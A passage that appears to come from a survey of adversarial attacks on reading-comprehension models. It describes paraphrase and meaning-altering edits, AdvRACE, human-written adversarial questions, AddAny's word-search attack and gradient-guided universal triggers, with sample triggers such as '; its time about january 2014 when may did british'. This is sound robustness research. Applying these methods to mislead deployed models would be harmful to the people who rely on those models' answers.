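Retraining helped somewhat. After Gan and Ng added 25,000 automatic paraphrases built from words in the passages to the training data, BERT's F1 on the hand-written set rose from 63.2 to 73.9 and BiDAF's from 38.3 to 47.5, while DrQA gained less than a point. A training method in *Improving Lexical Embeddings for Robust Question Answering* (2022) later raised BERT's F1 by 1.0 on Gan and Ng's generated paraphrases and 4.2 on their hand-written ones.

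### Edits that change the correct answer

A model that ignored small words would do well on most paraphrase tests. A test can detect such a model only if its edits change both the meaning and the correct answer. Schlegel, Nenadic and Batista-Navarro (2020) built such a test from edits of one to four words in *Semantics Altering Modifications for Evaluating Comprehension in Machine Reading*.

Their passages are invented football reports. In one, Naomi Daniel "curled in" a goal from 26 metres and Amanda Collins later scored from 23 metres. The question asks who scored the farthest goal, and the answer is Naomi Daniel. If she "almost curled in" the goal, the answer becomes Amanda Collins. The other five kinds of edit have the same effect:

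- "couldn't curl in"
- "was prevented from curling in"
- "didn't succeed in curling in"
- "lacked the nerve to curl in"
- "wouldn't find the opportunity to curl in"

A model that still answers "Naomi Daniel" is overstable. AddSent also tests for overstability, but it leaves the correct answer in place and adds a false one elsewhere. Here the model has to detect that the sentence that used to contain the answer no longer does.

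Schlegel and colleagues generated the reports from templates because a program that edits existing passages cannot determine how each edit affects the answer. With templates, the program can identify which goals count and compute the new answer. However, a model trained on Wikipedia may have had no training questions that compare distances, so it may fail for reasons unrelated to "almost". Each test item therefore has three versions of the passage: a baseline with the original sentence, an intervention with the edited sentence, and a control that leaves the sentence out. The control has the same correct answer as the intervention.

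Write *B*⁺, *I*⁺ and *C*⁺ for the sets of items that a model answers correctly in the baseline, intervention and control versions. The measure, Domain Independent Consistency Evaluation (*DICE*), is

$$\mathrm{DICE} = \frac{|B^{+} \cap I^{+} \cap C^{+}|}{|B^{+} \cap C^{+}|}$$

Suppose a model gets both the baseline and the control right for 600 of 1,000 items, and also gets the intervention right for 150 of those 600. Its DICE score is 150/600, or 0.25. The score excludes the other 400 items because the model may not have understood those questions.

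The test set has 4,200 such items. Schlegel and colleagues evaluated 12 model configurations trained on four datasets. Larger models tended to do better, but all the models did poorly on the edited sentences, even after the correction for unfamiliar material.

A low DICE score is better evidence than a high one because, as Schlegel and colleagues point out, a model could pass by following a simple rule that the test doesn't catch. For example, a model that ignored any sentence with an unusual verb phrase would skip "almost curled in" and get the answer right. It would also skip "easily curled in", where it should have kept its first answer. Edits that change the meaning and edits that keep it are therefore most informative together, since a model can pass the first test alone by changing its answer too readily, or the second alone by changing it too rarely.

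### Several perturbations in one multiple-choice test

Each of these tests covers one kind of change. *Benchmarking Robustness of Machine Reading Comprehension Models* (Si, Yang and colleagues, 2020) presents AdvRACE, which applies four attacks to the same 4,934 questions. The questions come from RACE, a dataset in which the model chooses among four options instead of returning a span, so an attacker can change the wrong options as well as the text.

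In one variant of AddSent, a program alters the question, joins it to one of the wrong options, and inserts the resulting sentence at a random place in the passage. It does this twice per question. For example, a passage about a boy who asks a councillor for a skateboard park gains the sentence "Larkin was trying to dissuade Mr. Lyons to beautify the neighbourhood." If the program finds no word to change, as happened for 28.9% of questions, it inserts "not".

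The program swaps two neighbouring letters inside a word, so "trying" becomes "tyring". It does this only to longer words in the question and to passage words that also occur in the question or options, about 7% of all words.

One method for RACE uses a span model to pick out phrases in the passage that look like answers, then replaces the three original wrong options with three of these phrases. RACE's correct answers don't appear word for word in the passage, so a model that favors exact matches will tend to choose a wrong option.

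*Wrong options written by a model.* A language model trained on exam questions writes three new wrong options.

Si and colleagues call the last two attacks distractor extraction and distractor generation, where "distractor" means a wrong option. None of the four consults the model under test. These are the percentages of questions that four models answered correctly:

| Test set | BERT | XLNet | RoBERTa | ALBERT |
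|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 68.5 | 79.9 | 83.7 | 86.0 |
| Added sentences | 25.5 | 54.1 | 62.3 | 69.2 |
| Swapped letters | 48.8 | 63.4 | 69.4 | 73.0 |
| Options from the passage | 32.9 | 44.0 | 48.8 | 52.0 |
| Options written by a model | 56.3 | 64.7 | 68.9 | 70.9 |

Random guessing would give 25% accuracy, so the added sentences reduced BERT to about chance. The three stronger models lost the most accuracy when options were copied from the passage. Si and colleagues think this is because the models rely heavily on matching text, which is also the weakness that AddSent exploits. Only the letter swaps test oversensitivity in the usual sense, because they change nothing but the spelling.

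Si and colleagues also tried replacing words and paraphrasing, but left both out of the benchmark because they did not work well on RACE. A good score on the benchmark is therefore weak evidence that a model can handle rewording.

### Edits from Wikipedia's history

All these changes were made to test models. Gan and Ng objected that AddSent's sentences would not occur in ordinary passages, and one could say the same of many rule-made edits. In *Pay Attention to Real World Perturbations!*, Wu, Schlegel and Batista-Navarro (2025) instead used edits that people had made for other reasons. They took them from Wikipedia, which is the source of SQuAD's passages and keeps every past version of its articles.

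The method works as follows:

1. For each article behind the benchmark's development set, a program downloads the full revision history and compares each version with the one before it.
2. It keeps pairs of paragraphs in which an editor modified existing text, provided both versions exceed 500 characters.
3. It looks for each benchmark passage among the earlier versions. When it finds a match, the later version becomes the edited passage. If the same passage matches several pairs, the program picks one at random.
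4. It keeps an edited passage only if, for at least one question, every reference answer still appears in it. The questions themselves don't change.

Wu and colleagues tested 16 encoder models (BERT and its relatives). The models' F1 fell by only 0.2% to 1.0% of its original value on SQuAD, and by 0.4% to 1.5% on SQuAD 2.0. On SQuAD 2.0's answerable questions, every model lost between 1.4% and 3.1%, but ten of the sixteen improved on questions without an answer. This would make sense if the edits made the models slightly more likely to reply that the passage contains no answer.

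The researchers took cases from SQuAD 2.0 in which at least one model answered correctly before the edit and wrongly after it, and compared them with cases that every model got right both before and after. Annotators sorted the edits by purpose, such as copy-editing, adding content or vandalism. The mix of purposes was similar in the two groups, so well-meant edits were about as likely to cause an error as vandalism. The groups differed in where the edits were made. Among answerable questions, the sentence containing the answer was unchanged in 71.5% of the cases that every model got right, compared with 34.5% of the cases in which a model went wrong.

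The paper also reports much larger losses, 12% to 32% of F1, for six encoder models on a "challenge" set drawn from SQuAD. Wu and colleagues built this set from questions that encoder models had already failed, and they let the program treat the later version of a passage as the original when that produced more failures. The set is useful for studying hard cases, including whether later language models also fail on them, but it doesn't show how often an ordinary edit causes an error.

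It is harder to say how natural edits compare with artificial ones. Wu and colleagues trained models on thirteen kinds of artificial noise, including scrambled letters, deleted words and synonyms chosen without the model scores that some attacks use. This made the models better at handling natural edits, in some cases more than training on natural edits did, so the two kinds of change seem to exploit some of the same weaknesses. Wu and colleagues also suggest that natural edits may be more effective at producing valid adversarial examples. Testing this would require giving the same models the same passages with both kinds of edit and having people check the failures.

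### How often rewording changes the answer by accident

The main objection to paraphrase attacks is that many of the paraphrases aren't paraphrases. If the new wording means something else, the model may be right to change its answer. The papers all had people check for this, but they checked different things:

| Source | What people judged | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ribeiro and colleagues | Generated rules for questions about images | Experts accepted 8.7 of 20 on average |
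| Ribeiro and colleagues | Generated rules for film reviews | Experts accepted 17.3 of 20 on average |
| Gan and Ng | Generated paraphrases, before selection | 78.1% equivalent |
| Si and colleagues | 50 altered questions for each attack | 98% to 100% valid |
| Wu and colleagues | 210 edited passages that had fooled a model | 86% valid |

The first row is the most worrying because the experts rejected more than half of the rules for images, even though every rule they saw had passed an automatic filter meant to guarantee 90% equivalence. One rejected rule replaced "on" with "in", which changed or broke questions such as "What is on the background?" Back-translation is therefore not a safe source of adversarial examples without a human check. Gan and Ng's figure supports this, since about a fifth of their paraphrases failed even after a strict similarity threshold.

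Si and colleagues' rates look much better, but one invalid question in a sample of 50 is compatible with a true rate of around one in ten. Their annotators also answered every unaltered question correctly but only 89.8% of those with added sentences. Si and colleagues attribute the mistakes to unrelated human error, which may be right, though it is a little odd that the annotators made no such errors on the unaltered questions.

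Wu and colleagues had two annotators answer each question from the edited passage, with a third to settle disagreements. Some examples may be invalid because the program checks only that the answer's words still appear somewhere in the passage, and an editor may have removed the statement that made them the answer. Unlike the other checks, the one by annotators covered only examples that had fooled a model. This group is more relevant because invalid examples can make up a much larger share of it. Suppose a method rewords 1,000 questions and changes the meaning of 50, and the model changes its answer on all 50. If it also errs on 2% of the 950 valid ones, that adds 19. The method is 95% valid overall, but 50 of the 69 apparent failures, or 72%, come from invalid questions.

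This matters most where the measured effect is small. BERT lost 3.2 points on Gan and Ng's 1,062 paraphrases, which is equivalent to about 33 questions going from full credit to none. If the annotators had missed a changed meaning in 3% of the questions, that alone could explain the drop. It probably doesn't, because two people had to approve each question. But they rated the paraphrases without trying to answer them, so there is no human score to compare with BERT's. The losses on the 56 hand-written questions are far too large to explain this way.

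Rules are easier to check than individual paraphrases because a person can judge a rule once instead of reading every question it produces. "What's" means the same as "What is" in all of BiDAF's failures under that rule, so its 2% effect is more convincing than a larger effect from paraphrases that nobody has read. Meaning-changing edits carry the opposite risk, that an edit might leave the old answer correct. Schlegel and colleagues' templates largely prevent this, but their passages all describe football matches.

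## Questions written by people against a live model

A rule produces only the kind of change its designer had in mind, but a person who writes questions while a model answers them can try anything, see immediately whether it worked, and then try something else. The passage stays the same and the question is new, so there is no original question to stay close to, and validity is the only one of Jia and Liang's two requirements that still applies.

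### How "Beat the AI" works

Bartolo, Roberts and colleagues (2020), in *Beat the AI*, used this method on SQuAD's passages:

1. A crowdworker reads a passage, writes a question and highlights the answer.
2. The model answers the question immediately.
3. A program computes the F1 score between the two answers. If it is above 40%, the model wins and the worker tries again. With this threshold, "New York City" still counts as correct when the worker highlighted "New York".
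4. If the model loses, the question goes on to further checks.

The instructions told workers to avoid words from the passage and to ask only questions with a single valid answer.

Bartolo and colleagues ran the procedure separately with BiDAF, BERT and RoBERTa. All three models were trained on SQuAD, where they scored 77.5, 90.3 and 93.6 F1 respectively. For each model, the researchers collected 10,000 training questions, 1,000 validation questions and 1,000 test questions, which made 36,000 across the three models. Workers beat BiDAF with 59.4% of their questions, BERT with 47.1% and RoBERTa with 44.0%.

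The procedure keeps the questions on which the worker and the model disagree, and sometimes the worker is wrong. Bartolo and colleagues therefore screened workers with practice tasks, reviewed samples of their questions by hand, and discarded all the work of anyone whose success rate fell below 80%. For the validation and test sets, three other people also answered each question, and a question stayed only if at least one of them gave a matching answer. About 88% of the questions written against BiDAF passed, as did 85% for BERT and 83% for RoBERTa. The training questions did not go through this last check, so they probably include more bad ones.

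Requiring only one match out of three is a lenient standard. On the test questions that passed, a randomly chosen validator scored 78.5 F1 on those written against BiDAF, 76.9 on those written against BERT and 73.7 on those written against RoBERTa. The questions that fooled stronger models were also harder for people, so a model's score on them should be compared with a human score in the seventies rather than with 100.

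### How the questions differ from SQuAD's

Bartolo and colleagues labelled 100 questions from each set by hand. The passage stated the answer in nearly the same words as the question for 57% of the SQuAD questions, but for only 8% of those written against BiDAF. The longest run of words that a question shares with its passage averages three words in SQuAD and two in the set written against RoBERTa. Questions written against a model use more paraphrase and more often require outside knowledge or combining several facts, especially when the model is strong. Fewer of their answers are dates, names or numbers.

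Each set of questions also reflects the weaknesses of the model it was written against. Comparison questions make up 11% of the BiDAF set, but only 1% of the BERT set and 3% of the RoBERTa set. Bartolo and colleagues think this is because BiDAF was worse at comparisons.

### Scores across the three models

The models that workers had played against got no exact matches on their own sets, because the procedure rejected every question they answered correctly. To see how hard the questions were more generally, Bartolo and colleagues trained new copies of each model on SQuAD. These are the average F1 scores over ten copies:

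| Victim model | SQuAD | Written against BiDAF | Written against BERT | Written against RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiDAF | 70.1 | 21.3 | 17.3 | 16.8 |
| BERT | 86.9 | 60.5 | 35.9 | 28.9 |
| RoBERTa | 86.3 | 64.3 | 43.5 | 26.7 |

(The SQuAD scores are lower than those above because this comparison uses one reference answer per question.)

Questions written against a strong model also fool weaker ones. BiDAF does worse on questions written against BERT and RoBERTa than on those written against BiDAF itself. The effect is smaller in the other direction, but RoBERTa still scores 22 points lower on questions written against BiDAF than on SQuAD.

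Some of the questions' difficulty is specific to the trained copy of the model they were written against. The original RoBERTa exactly matched none of the answers to the questions written against it, while copies that differed only in their random starting values and the order of the training data matched 16.1%. Bartolo and colleagues therefore suggest having workers write against several models at once.

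RoBERTa beats BERT on the first two adversarial sets but scores slightly lower than BERT on the set written against RoBERTa. In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) found the same kind of bias in small experiments on Bartolo and colleagues' questions, known as AdversarialQA, and on a dataset for another task. The questions lowered scores broadly but lowered the source model's disproportionately, so a ranking that includes the source model is unfair to it.

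### Training on questions written against a weaker model

If a set only recorded one model's quirks, training on it would do little for a different model. Bartolo and colleagues tested this by training each model on 10,000 questions from a single source. The SQuAD questions came from the same passages as the adversarial ones, so the choice of passage can't explain the differences in F1:

| Model | Trained on | SQuAD | Against BiDAF | Against BERT | Against RoBERTa |
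|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiDAF | SQuAD | 54.3 | 15.7 | 13.5 | 13.5 |
| BiDAF | Against BiDAF | 20.9 | 11.6 | 14.8 | 13.5 |
| BiDAF | Against BERT | 19.8 | 14.4 | 14.5 | 15.0 |
| BiDAF | Against RoBERTa | 20.2 | 13.5 | 17.0 | 16.0 |
| BERT | SQuAD | 82.7 | 49.3 | 27.3 | 23.0 |
| BERT | Against BiDAF | 80.6 | 61.1 | 48.8 | 42.5 |
| BERT | Against BERT | 75.7 | 57.5 | 47.9 | 40.0 |
| BERT | Against RoBERTa | 71.7 | 52.0 | 45.9 | 41.2 |
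| RoBERTa | SQuAD | 82.8 | 53.8 | 34.0 | 22.1 |
| RoBERTa | Against BiDAF | 80.0 | 64.3 | 51.5 | 39.9 |
| RoBERTa | Against BERT | 75.1 | 60.7 | 49.8 | 38.8 |
| RoBERTa | Against RoBERTa | 72.1 | 57.1 | 49.5 | 41.0 |

Questions written against BiDAF, the weakest model, were very useful for training the stronger ones. They raised RoBERTa's score on questions written against RoBERTa from 22.1 to 39.9, almost as much as training on that kind of question did. They also lowered BERT's and RoBERTa's SQuAD scores by only two or three points, whereas training on questions written against RoBERTa lowered them by about eleven. BiDAF itself barely improved after training on any adversarial set, and its SQuAD score fell by more than 30 points.

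The loss on SQuAD disappears when the adversarial questions are added to ordinary training data. After training on all of SQuAD plus the three adversarial sets, RoBERTa scored 86.9 on SQuAD and 74.1, 65.1 and 52.7 on the sets written against BiDAF, BERT and RoBERTa, respectively. The 74.1 is already close to the human score of 78.5, so a set written against a weak model can quite quickly become too easy to be a good test, even if it remains useful for training.

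### Quiz writers who can see what drives the prediction

*Trick Me If You Can* (Wallace, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2018) showed question writers the model's answer and the words that had led to it, whereas Bartolo and colleagues' workers saw only the answer. The writers wrote questions for Quizbowl, a trivia competition in which each question is a paragraph of progressively easier clues and players may interrupt as soon as they know the answer. Quizbowl has no passage to read, so the study is evidence about a way of writing questions rather than about reading comprehension itself.

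The interface listed the model's top five guesses, marked the point at which it first got the answer right, and highlighted the most influential words. For a neural model with output probability *f*, the importance of word *i* was

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial v_i} \cdot v_i$$

where *v*ᵢ is the list of numbers that represents the word. This approximates how far the probability would fall if the word were removed, and it requires white-box access. The other source model was a search system, for which the interface highlighted the words that matched stored text.

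In one example, a writer started a question about Brahms by naming Karl Ferdinand Pohl, who had shown the composer some pieces, and the system answered correctly. The writer noticed that Pohl's name appears on Brahms's Wikipedia page and replaced it with a description of him as the archivist of the Vienna Musikverein. The system then answered Chopin. A later clue, the title "Variations on a Theme by Haydn", led the system to answer Brahms again, so the writer put the title in German.

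In this way, 115 writers produced 1,213 questions. In a sample of 100, 38 paraphrased familiar clues, 26 used clues the models had never seen, and 25 required several steps of reasoning. A few suggested the wrong kind of answer. One opened with a clue about an appearance in the film *Contact*, and the neural model answered "Don Cheadle" instead of Bill Clinton.

The questions were not harder for people. Wallace and colleagues read experienced players 60 of them mixed with 60 ordinary questions. The players got 89.7% of the adversarial questions right and 84.2% of the ordinary ones, and they answered the adversarial ones earlier. The difference in accuracy could be due to chance. This is better evidence of validity than Bartolo and colleagues' one match out of three, though the players know a lot of trivia.

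Questions written against the search system also fooled neural models, probably because writers had removed names and familiar phrases, which both kinds of system rely on. One neural model that no writer had targeted answered 54.1% of ordinary questions correctly but 32.4% of these. Questions written against a neural model barely affected the search system, probably because it mostly ignores the unfamiliar clues that can confuse a neural model.

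Writers said the tool was most useful for spotting overused clues. Wallace and colleagues had no comparison group working without the highlights, so it's unclear how much the highlights helped writers who could already see the model's guesses.

### Whether the data helps on ordinary questions

In *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021) tested whether questions written to fool a model make better training data than questions written without one. They randomly assigned crowdworkers to try to fool BERT, to try to fool ELECTRA, another pretrained model, or to write questions with no model present. All three groups worked from the same 10,000 passages, and the first two earned a bonus for each question that fooled the model.

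For each passage, the researchers counted the questions that had fooled the model. They then built three training sets with that number of questions per passage: the ones that succeeded, a random draw from all the adversarial attempts, and a random draw from the questions written without a model. The table shows F1 for RoBERTa after training on each set from the BERT experiment, with 11,300 questions per set:

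| Test | Successful attempts | All attempts | No model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bartolo and colleagues, against BERT | 42.5 | 43.6 | 32.1 |
| Bartolo and colleagues, against RoBERTa | 32.2 | 31.6 | 23.4 |
| SQuAD | 77.6 | 81.4 | 82.2 |
| NewsQA | 50.7 | 56.1 | 61.9 |
| TriviaQA | 45.9 | 52.5 | 58.3 |
| DROP | 46.8 | 51.2 | 38.9 |

Training on adversarial questions improved results on adversarial tests but usually worsened them on other tests. One exception was DROP, whose makers also used a model to reject easy questions. When Kaushik and colleagues trained BERT, questions written without a model gave significantly better results than adversarial questions on 9 of 12 outside datasets.

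Questions that fooled the model were usually worse training data than a random sample of all the questions written to fool it. Kaushik and colleagues take this to mean that trying to fool a model matters more than succeeding. Bad questions could also explain the result, since they are most common among those that fooled the model, and other workers checked only about a fifth of the questions.

The incentive also changed what people asked about. In one set of 1,130 questions, 148 of those written without a model began with "when", compared with 50 of those that had fooled BERT. BERT was probably good at dates, so workers asked about them less often. Kaushik and colleagues suggest giving workers an existing question to edit, which would limit how far the mix of topics can shift.

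These results conflict less with Bartolo and colleagues' than they seem to. Kaushik and colleagues used only strong source models, and Bartolo and colleagues also found that training on questions written against BERT or RoBERTa lowered scores on SQuAD. Neither study had workers write against a model that kept improving.

*Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit* (Wallace, Williams and colleagues, 2021) argued that the benefit of writing training data against a model appears only after many rounds. The task was natural language inference, in which a model judges whether a sentence follows from a passage. Over 20 rounds, crowdworkers wrote 11,000 sentences with no model, 11,000 against a fixed model, and 11,000 against a model retrained after every round. The researchers tested models trained on each set on about 1,000 sentences that experts had written without a model. Training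 on the sentences written with no model worked best for the first four rounds, but by the end, training on those written against the retrained model gave 26% fewer errors than training on those written with no model.

This is good evidence against the claim that adversarial data helps only on adversarial tests. But the training and test sentences were all about the same ten paragraphs, so the experiment doesn't show that the gain would carry over to new passages or to reading comprehension.

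### Scoring whether questions are still adversarial

A question that fooled BERT in 2020 may be easy for a later model, and one that still fools models may simply be ambiguous. Sung, Gor and colleagues (2024), in *Is your benchmark truly adversarial?*, propose a measure called AdvScore that takes both problems into account. It uses item response theory, a method from educational testing, to estimate the probability that a person or model answers a question correctly:

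$$p = \sigma\big(\gamma(\beta - \theta)\big)$$

Here *β* is the skill of the person or model, *θ* is the question's difficulty, and *γ* is how sharply the chance of success rises with skill. The function *σ* converts any number into a probability, and gives 0.5 when skill equals difficulty. A question's score is then

$$\mathrm{AdvScore} = \frac{\mu}{1 + \delta}\,(1 + \kappa)$$

where *μ* is the estimated probability of success for skilled people minus that for skilled models. "Skilled" means above the average of one's own group. The term *δ* measures how much the estimates differ among expert people, as a sign of ambiguity, and *κ* runs from 0 to 1 and is higher for questions that separate strong from weak answerers. If skilled people have a 0.8 chance and skilled models 0.6, with *δ* = 0.1 and *κ* = 0.9, the score is 0.2/1.1 × 1.9, or about 0.35. A negative score means that models do better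 than people.

Sung and colleagues scored four datasets using ten language and retrieval models released up to 2024:

| Dataset | Human advantage (*μ*) | AdvScore |
|---|---|---|
| AdvQA | 0.17 | 0.31 |
| Trick Me If You Can | 0.09 | 0.13 |
| FM2 (claims to judge true or false) | −0.05 | −0.07 |
| Bamboogle (two-step general knowledge) | −0.12 | −0.21 |

*Trick Me If You Can* had the highest score against 2020 models, but its score fell sharply over the next four years. Bamboogle and FM2 have had negative scores since 2022.

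Sung and colleagues recruited trivia writers for their AdvQA dataset because crowdworkers in early trials often wrote ambiguous questions. The trivia writers wrote their questions in 2023 against small models and a retrieval system. An editor and competing teams of players then helped cut the set from 399 questions to 182. One remaining question asks for the president of the country that the second letter of "BRICS" stands for. People answered "Putin", while GPT-4 answered "Russia".

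AdvScore's explicit penalty for ambiguity, *δ*, cannot exceed 0.5 and can reduce a score by at most a third, so most of the protection against ambiguous questions has to come from *μ* and *κ*. The score also depends on which models are tested. The ten models include a retrieval system from 2020 and small versions of Llama, and adding stronger models would probably lower every dataset's score. The newest are from the generation of GPT-4 and Llama 3, so AdvQA's lead over the other datasets doesn't show that its questions are still hard for the models of 2026.

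*AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) uses human-written adversarial questions, some designed to favour people and others to favour AI, to study when people working with a model rely too much or too little on its answers.

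## Searching for word sequences that need not make sense

A program can try thousands of alterations and keep whichever brings the model closest to an error, while a person writing questions against a live model tries a few wordings and thinks about why they worked. The program's alterations also don't have to be grammatical. AddAny, which Jia and Liang tested alongside AddSent, adds ten words to the end of the passage, whether or not they form a sentence.

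### How AddAny works

For each question, the program does the following:

1. It picks ten words at random from the 1,000 most frequent words in the Brown corpus, a standard collection of American English, and appends them to the passage.
2. It goes through the ten positions in random order. At each one, it draws 20 random common words and adds every word in the question to this list. It tries each word on the list at that position, leaving the other nine unchanged, and runs the model on each version.
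3. It keeps the word that gives the lowest expected F1, which is the average F1 of the model's possible answers weighted by their probabilities.
4. If the model's most likely answer has an F1 of 0, meaning that it shares no words with the correct answer, the program stops and returns the sequence.
5. If it has gone through all ten positions three times without success, it starts four more random sequences and works on all five in parallel for three more rounds.

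The extra sequences help because the program changes only one word at a time. It can get stuck on a sequence that no single replacement improves, even though replacing two words together would.

Nizar and Kobren (2020) give an example of such a search's output in *Leveraging Extracted Model Adversaries for Improved Black Box Attacks*. The passage is about theatres in Warsaw, and the question asks which theatre was the best example of "Polish monumental theatre". BERT at first correctly answers "Wojciech Bogusławski Theatre". When "theatre best monumental example was example theatre example land main" is added, it answers "land main". Eight of the ten added words come from the question, and the other two make up the model's new answer.

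### Why the search needs probabilities

Write *w* for the ten added words and *P*(*s*) for the probability that the model gives to span *s* when it reads the passage followed by *w*. The quantity that AddAny tries to lower is

$$\mathbb{E}[F_1] = \sum_{s} P(s \mid p + w,\, q) \cdot F_1(s, a)$$

Take the question "What city did Tesla move to in 1880?", whose correct answer is "Prague". The passage says that Tesla's uncles helped him "leave Gospić for Prague". Suppose the program replaces one of the ten added words with "city", a word from the question, and the model's probabilities change like this:

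| Possible answer | F1 | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prague | 1 | 0.60 | 0.49 |
| for Prague | 0.67 | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| Gospić | 0 | 0.25 | 0.42 |

Before the replacement, expected F1 is 0.60 × 1 + 0.15 × 0.67 + 0.25 × 0, or 0.70. Afterwards it is 0.49 + 0.06 + 0, or 0.55. The model's final answer is "Prague" both times, so F1 computed from the final answer alone would stay at 1 and give the program no basis for choosing "city" over any other word. The drop in expected F1 shows that "city" helped. If the program keeps it and finds another helpful word at the next position, "Gospić" may become more probable than "Prague".

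Jia and Liang rejected a search guided by the F1 of the model's top answer because that score stays constant over many changes and then jumps, which makes it hard to optimise.

AddAny does not need the model's parameters or gradients, but Nizar and Kobren call it a white-box attack because, by their definition, a black-box attacker sees only the model's final answers.

### Scores on the source model

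Jia and Liang ran AddAny on 1,000 SQuAD questions, using the four models on which they had developed AddSent. They also ran a variant called AddCommon, which searches in the same way but can use only common words and not the words of the question. Nizar and Kobren later repeated AddAny on BERT with the same settings. These are the F1 scores:

| Model | Original passages | AddAny | AddCommon |
|---|---|---|---|
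| Match-LSTM, single | 71.4 | 7.6 | 38.9 |
| Match-LSTM, ensemble | 75.4 | 11.7 | 51.0 |
| BiDAF, single | 75.5 | 4.8 | 41.7 |
| BiDAF, ensemble | 80.0 | 2.7 | 52.6 |
| BERT | 89.9 | 5.9 | not tested |

Jia and Liang report that the mean F1 of their four models fell from 75.7 to 6.7 under AddAny, compared with 31.3 under AddSent. The search stops only when the top answer has an F1 of exactly 0, so a successful search adds nothing to the average. The BiDAF ensemble's score of 2.7 therefore means that the search failed on at least 2.7% of the questions, and the Match-LSTM ensemble's 11.7 means that it failed on at least 11.7%. The failure rates are higher if some answers to those questions earned only partial credit.

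AddAny tries far more alterations than AddSent (sometimes thousands for a single question), measures whether they bring the model closer to a wrong answer, and doesn't have to produce grammatical sentences. The experiments don't show how much each of these advantages contributes.

AddCommon shows how much the question's words matter. Without them, the mean F1 was 46.1, compared with 6.7 under AddAny. This comparison slightly overstates their importance, because leaving them out also gives the search fewer candidates at each position. The AddCommon mean is close to the mean of about 43 for the same four models under AddOneSent, so a long search among common words did about as much damage as a single random sentence that resembled the question.

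A drop of almost 30 points is still large for words that the program drew without looking at the question. Unlike AddSent, which adds a plausible false answer, AddCommon needn't add anything that looks like an answer of the right type. The ensembles scored 11 to 12 points higher than the single models against AddCommon. This may be because some common-word sequences exploit quirks of a particular trained network, and averaging several networks reduces the effect of those quirks. Against AddAny, however, the BiDAF ensemble did slightly worse than the single BiDAF model.

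BERT scored almost ten points higher than the best older model on the original passages, but its score under AddAny was within the older models' range. The pretraining that improved its answers to ordinary questions had not protected it from this search. Nizar and Kobren also tried putting the added text before the passage. Overall scores were similar, although some examples fooled the model only in one position. They mainly wanted to attack models whose probabilities are hidden, and they developed a variant called AddAny-kBest to do this.

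### Whether the correct answer survives

AddAny has no step that prevents the added words from contradicting the correct answer. It relies on ten words chosen this way being very unlikely to state anything. Jia and Liang read 100 cases in which AddAny had fooled the BiDAF ensemble and found no contradictions. With a sample of 100, the true share of invalid examples could still be as high as about 3%, but finding none is a better result than AddSent's, even though crowdworkers filter AddSent's sentences.

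"Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems" doesn't measure human accuracy on AddAny, on the grounds that the search requires too many queries to run against people. That rules out repeating the search with human readers, but people could have answered the same questions with the finished sequences that fooled BiDAF added to the passages. This would have needed only one set of human answers. People would probably have done well, since the added words make no claim that could mislead them, but the paper doesn't include this test.

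It is harder to judge whether AddAny meets Jia and Liang's other requirement, that an altered example should be close to the original. Like AddSent, AddAny leaves the original passage and question intact. However, no ordinary passage ends with a string like "example land main", so a model's failure on such text is weaker evidence about the errors it will make in normal use.

### One sequence for every passage

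AddAny runs a new search for every question, whereas a universal trigger needs only one search and can then be added to any passage. In *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019) searched for triggers that would make a model give a particular answer to all questions of one type, such as those that begin with "who".

The attacker first chooses a target answer, such as "donald trump", and puts it inside a sequence of about ten words and punctuation marks. The target stays fixed while the program searches for the words around it. Write *z* for the whole trigger, *ã* for the target answer inside it, and *D* for a set of passages and questions. The program looks for the trigger that minimises the average loss:

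$$\min_{z} \; \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{(p,q) \in D} L\big(\tilde{a},\, f(z + p,\, q)\big)$$

For a span model, the loss is

$$L = -\log P_{\text{start}}(\tilde{a}) - \log P_{\text{end}}(\tilde{a})$$

where the two probabilities are those that the model gives to the first and last word of the target as the start and end of its answer. If they are 0.5 and 0.4, the loss is 0.69 + 0.92, or 1.61. If both rise to 0.9, the loss falls to 0.21.

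AddAny is designed to make any wrong answer more likely, whereas this search targets one chosen answer. The search also averages over many examples, so it favours words that help with many passages. A word that works very well on one passage but has no effect on the others barely lowers the average.

### Estimating the effect of a replacement

Trying every word at every position would be slow, because each trial requires running the model on a whole batch of examples. Wallace and colleagues therefore use gradients, which require white-box access, to estimate which replacements are worth trying. They adapted the idea from *HotFlip*, an earlier attack on text classifiers.

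A model represents each word as a list of numbers, called its embedding. Write *e* for the embedding of the current word at some position, *e′* for that of a possible replacement, and *g* for the gradient of the average loss with respect to *e*. The estimated change in the loss is

$$\Delta L \approx (e' - e) \cdot g$$

Suppose embeddings had only two numbers, with *e* = (1, 0) and *g* = (0.2, −0.5). A replacement with the embedding (0, 1) differs from the current word by (−1, 1), so the estimated change in the loss is −1 × 0.2 + 1 × (−0.5), or −0.7. One with the embedding (1, 0.5) differs by (0, 0.5), which gives −0.25. The program would rank the first replacement higher because it should lower the loss more.

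Once the program has the gradient, it can score every word in the vocabulary without running the model again. According to Wallace and colleagues, this scoring takes less computation than a single run of any of their models. AddAny has to run the model for each candidate, so it considers only 20 common words and the words of the question.

The estimate is a first-order approximation, which treats the loss as changing linearly from one embedding to the other. This works well for tiny changes, but replacing a word is a large change, and its effect also depends on the rest of the trigger. A word with a good estimate may therefore turn out to be useless.

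The program therefore uses the estimates only to draw up a shortlist, which it tests with a beam search:

1. It starts with a trigger in which every word except the target answer is "the".
2. It moves through the trigger from left to right. At each position, it takes the 20 words with the best estimates and measures the actual loss with each of them on a batch of examples.
3. It keeps the five best sequences found so far and tries the shortlisted words at the next position in each of them.
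4. It repeats the process with new batches until the trigger stops improving.

The program keeps five sequences so that it can retain a word that doesn't look best at first but works well with a later one. This improved the attacks on SQuAD considerably, but made little or no difference when Wallace and colleagues attacked text classifiers. They also tried several random starting points and reached a similar loss from each, so many triggers probably work about equally well.

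### How often triggers produce the chosen answer

Wallace and colleagues built their triggers against a version of BiDAF, using 2,000 examples held out from SQuAD's training data. They then put each trigger in front of the passages in SQuAD's development set. The trigger for "when" questions was "; its time about january 2014 when may did british".

An attack counted as successful only if the model returned exactly the target answer. As a baseline, the researchers also tried adding the target answer alone:

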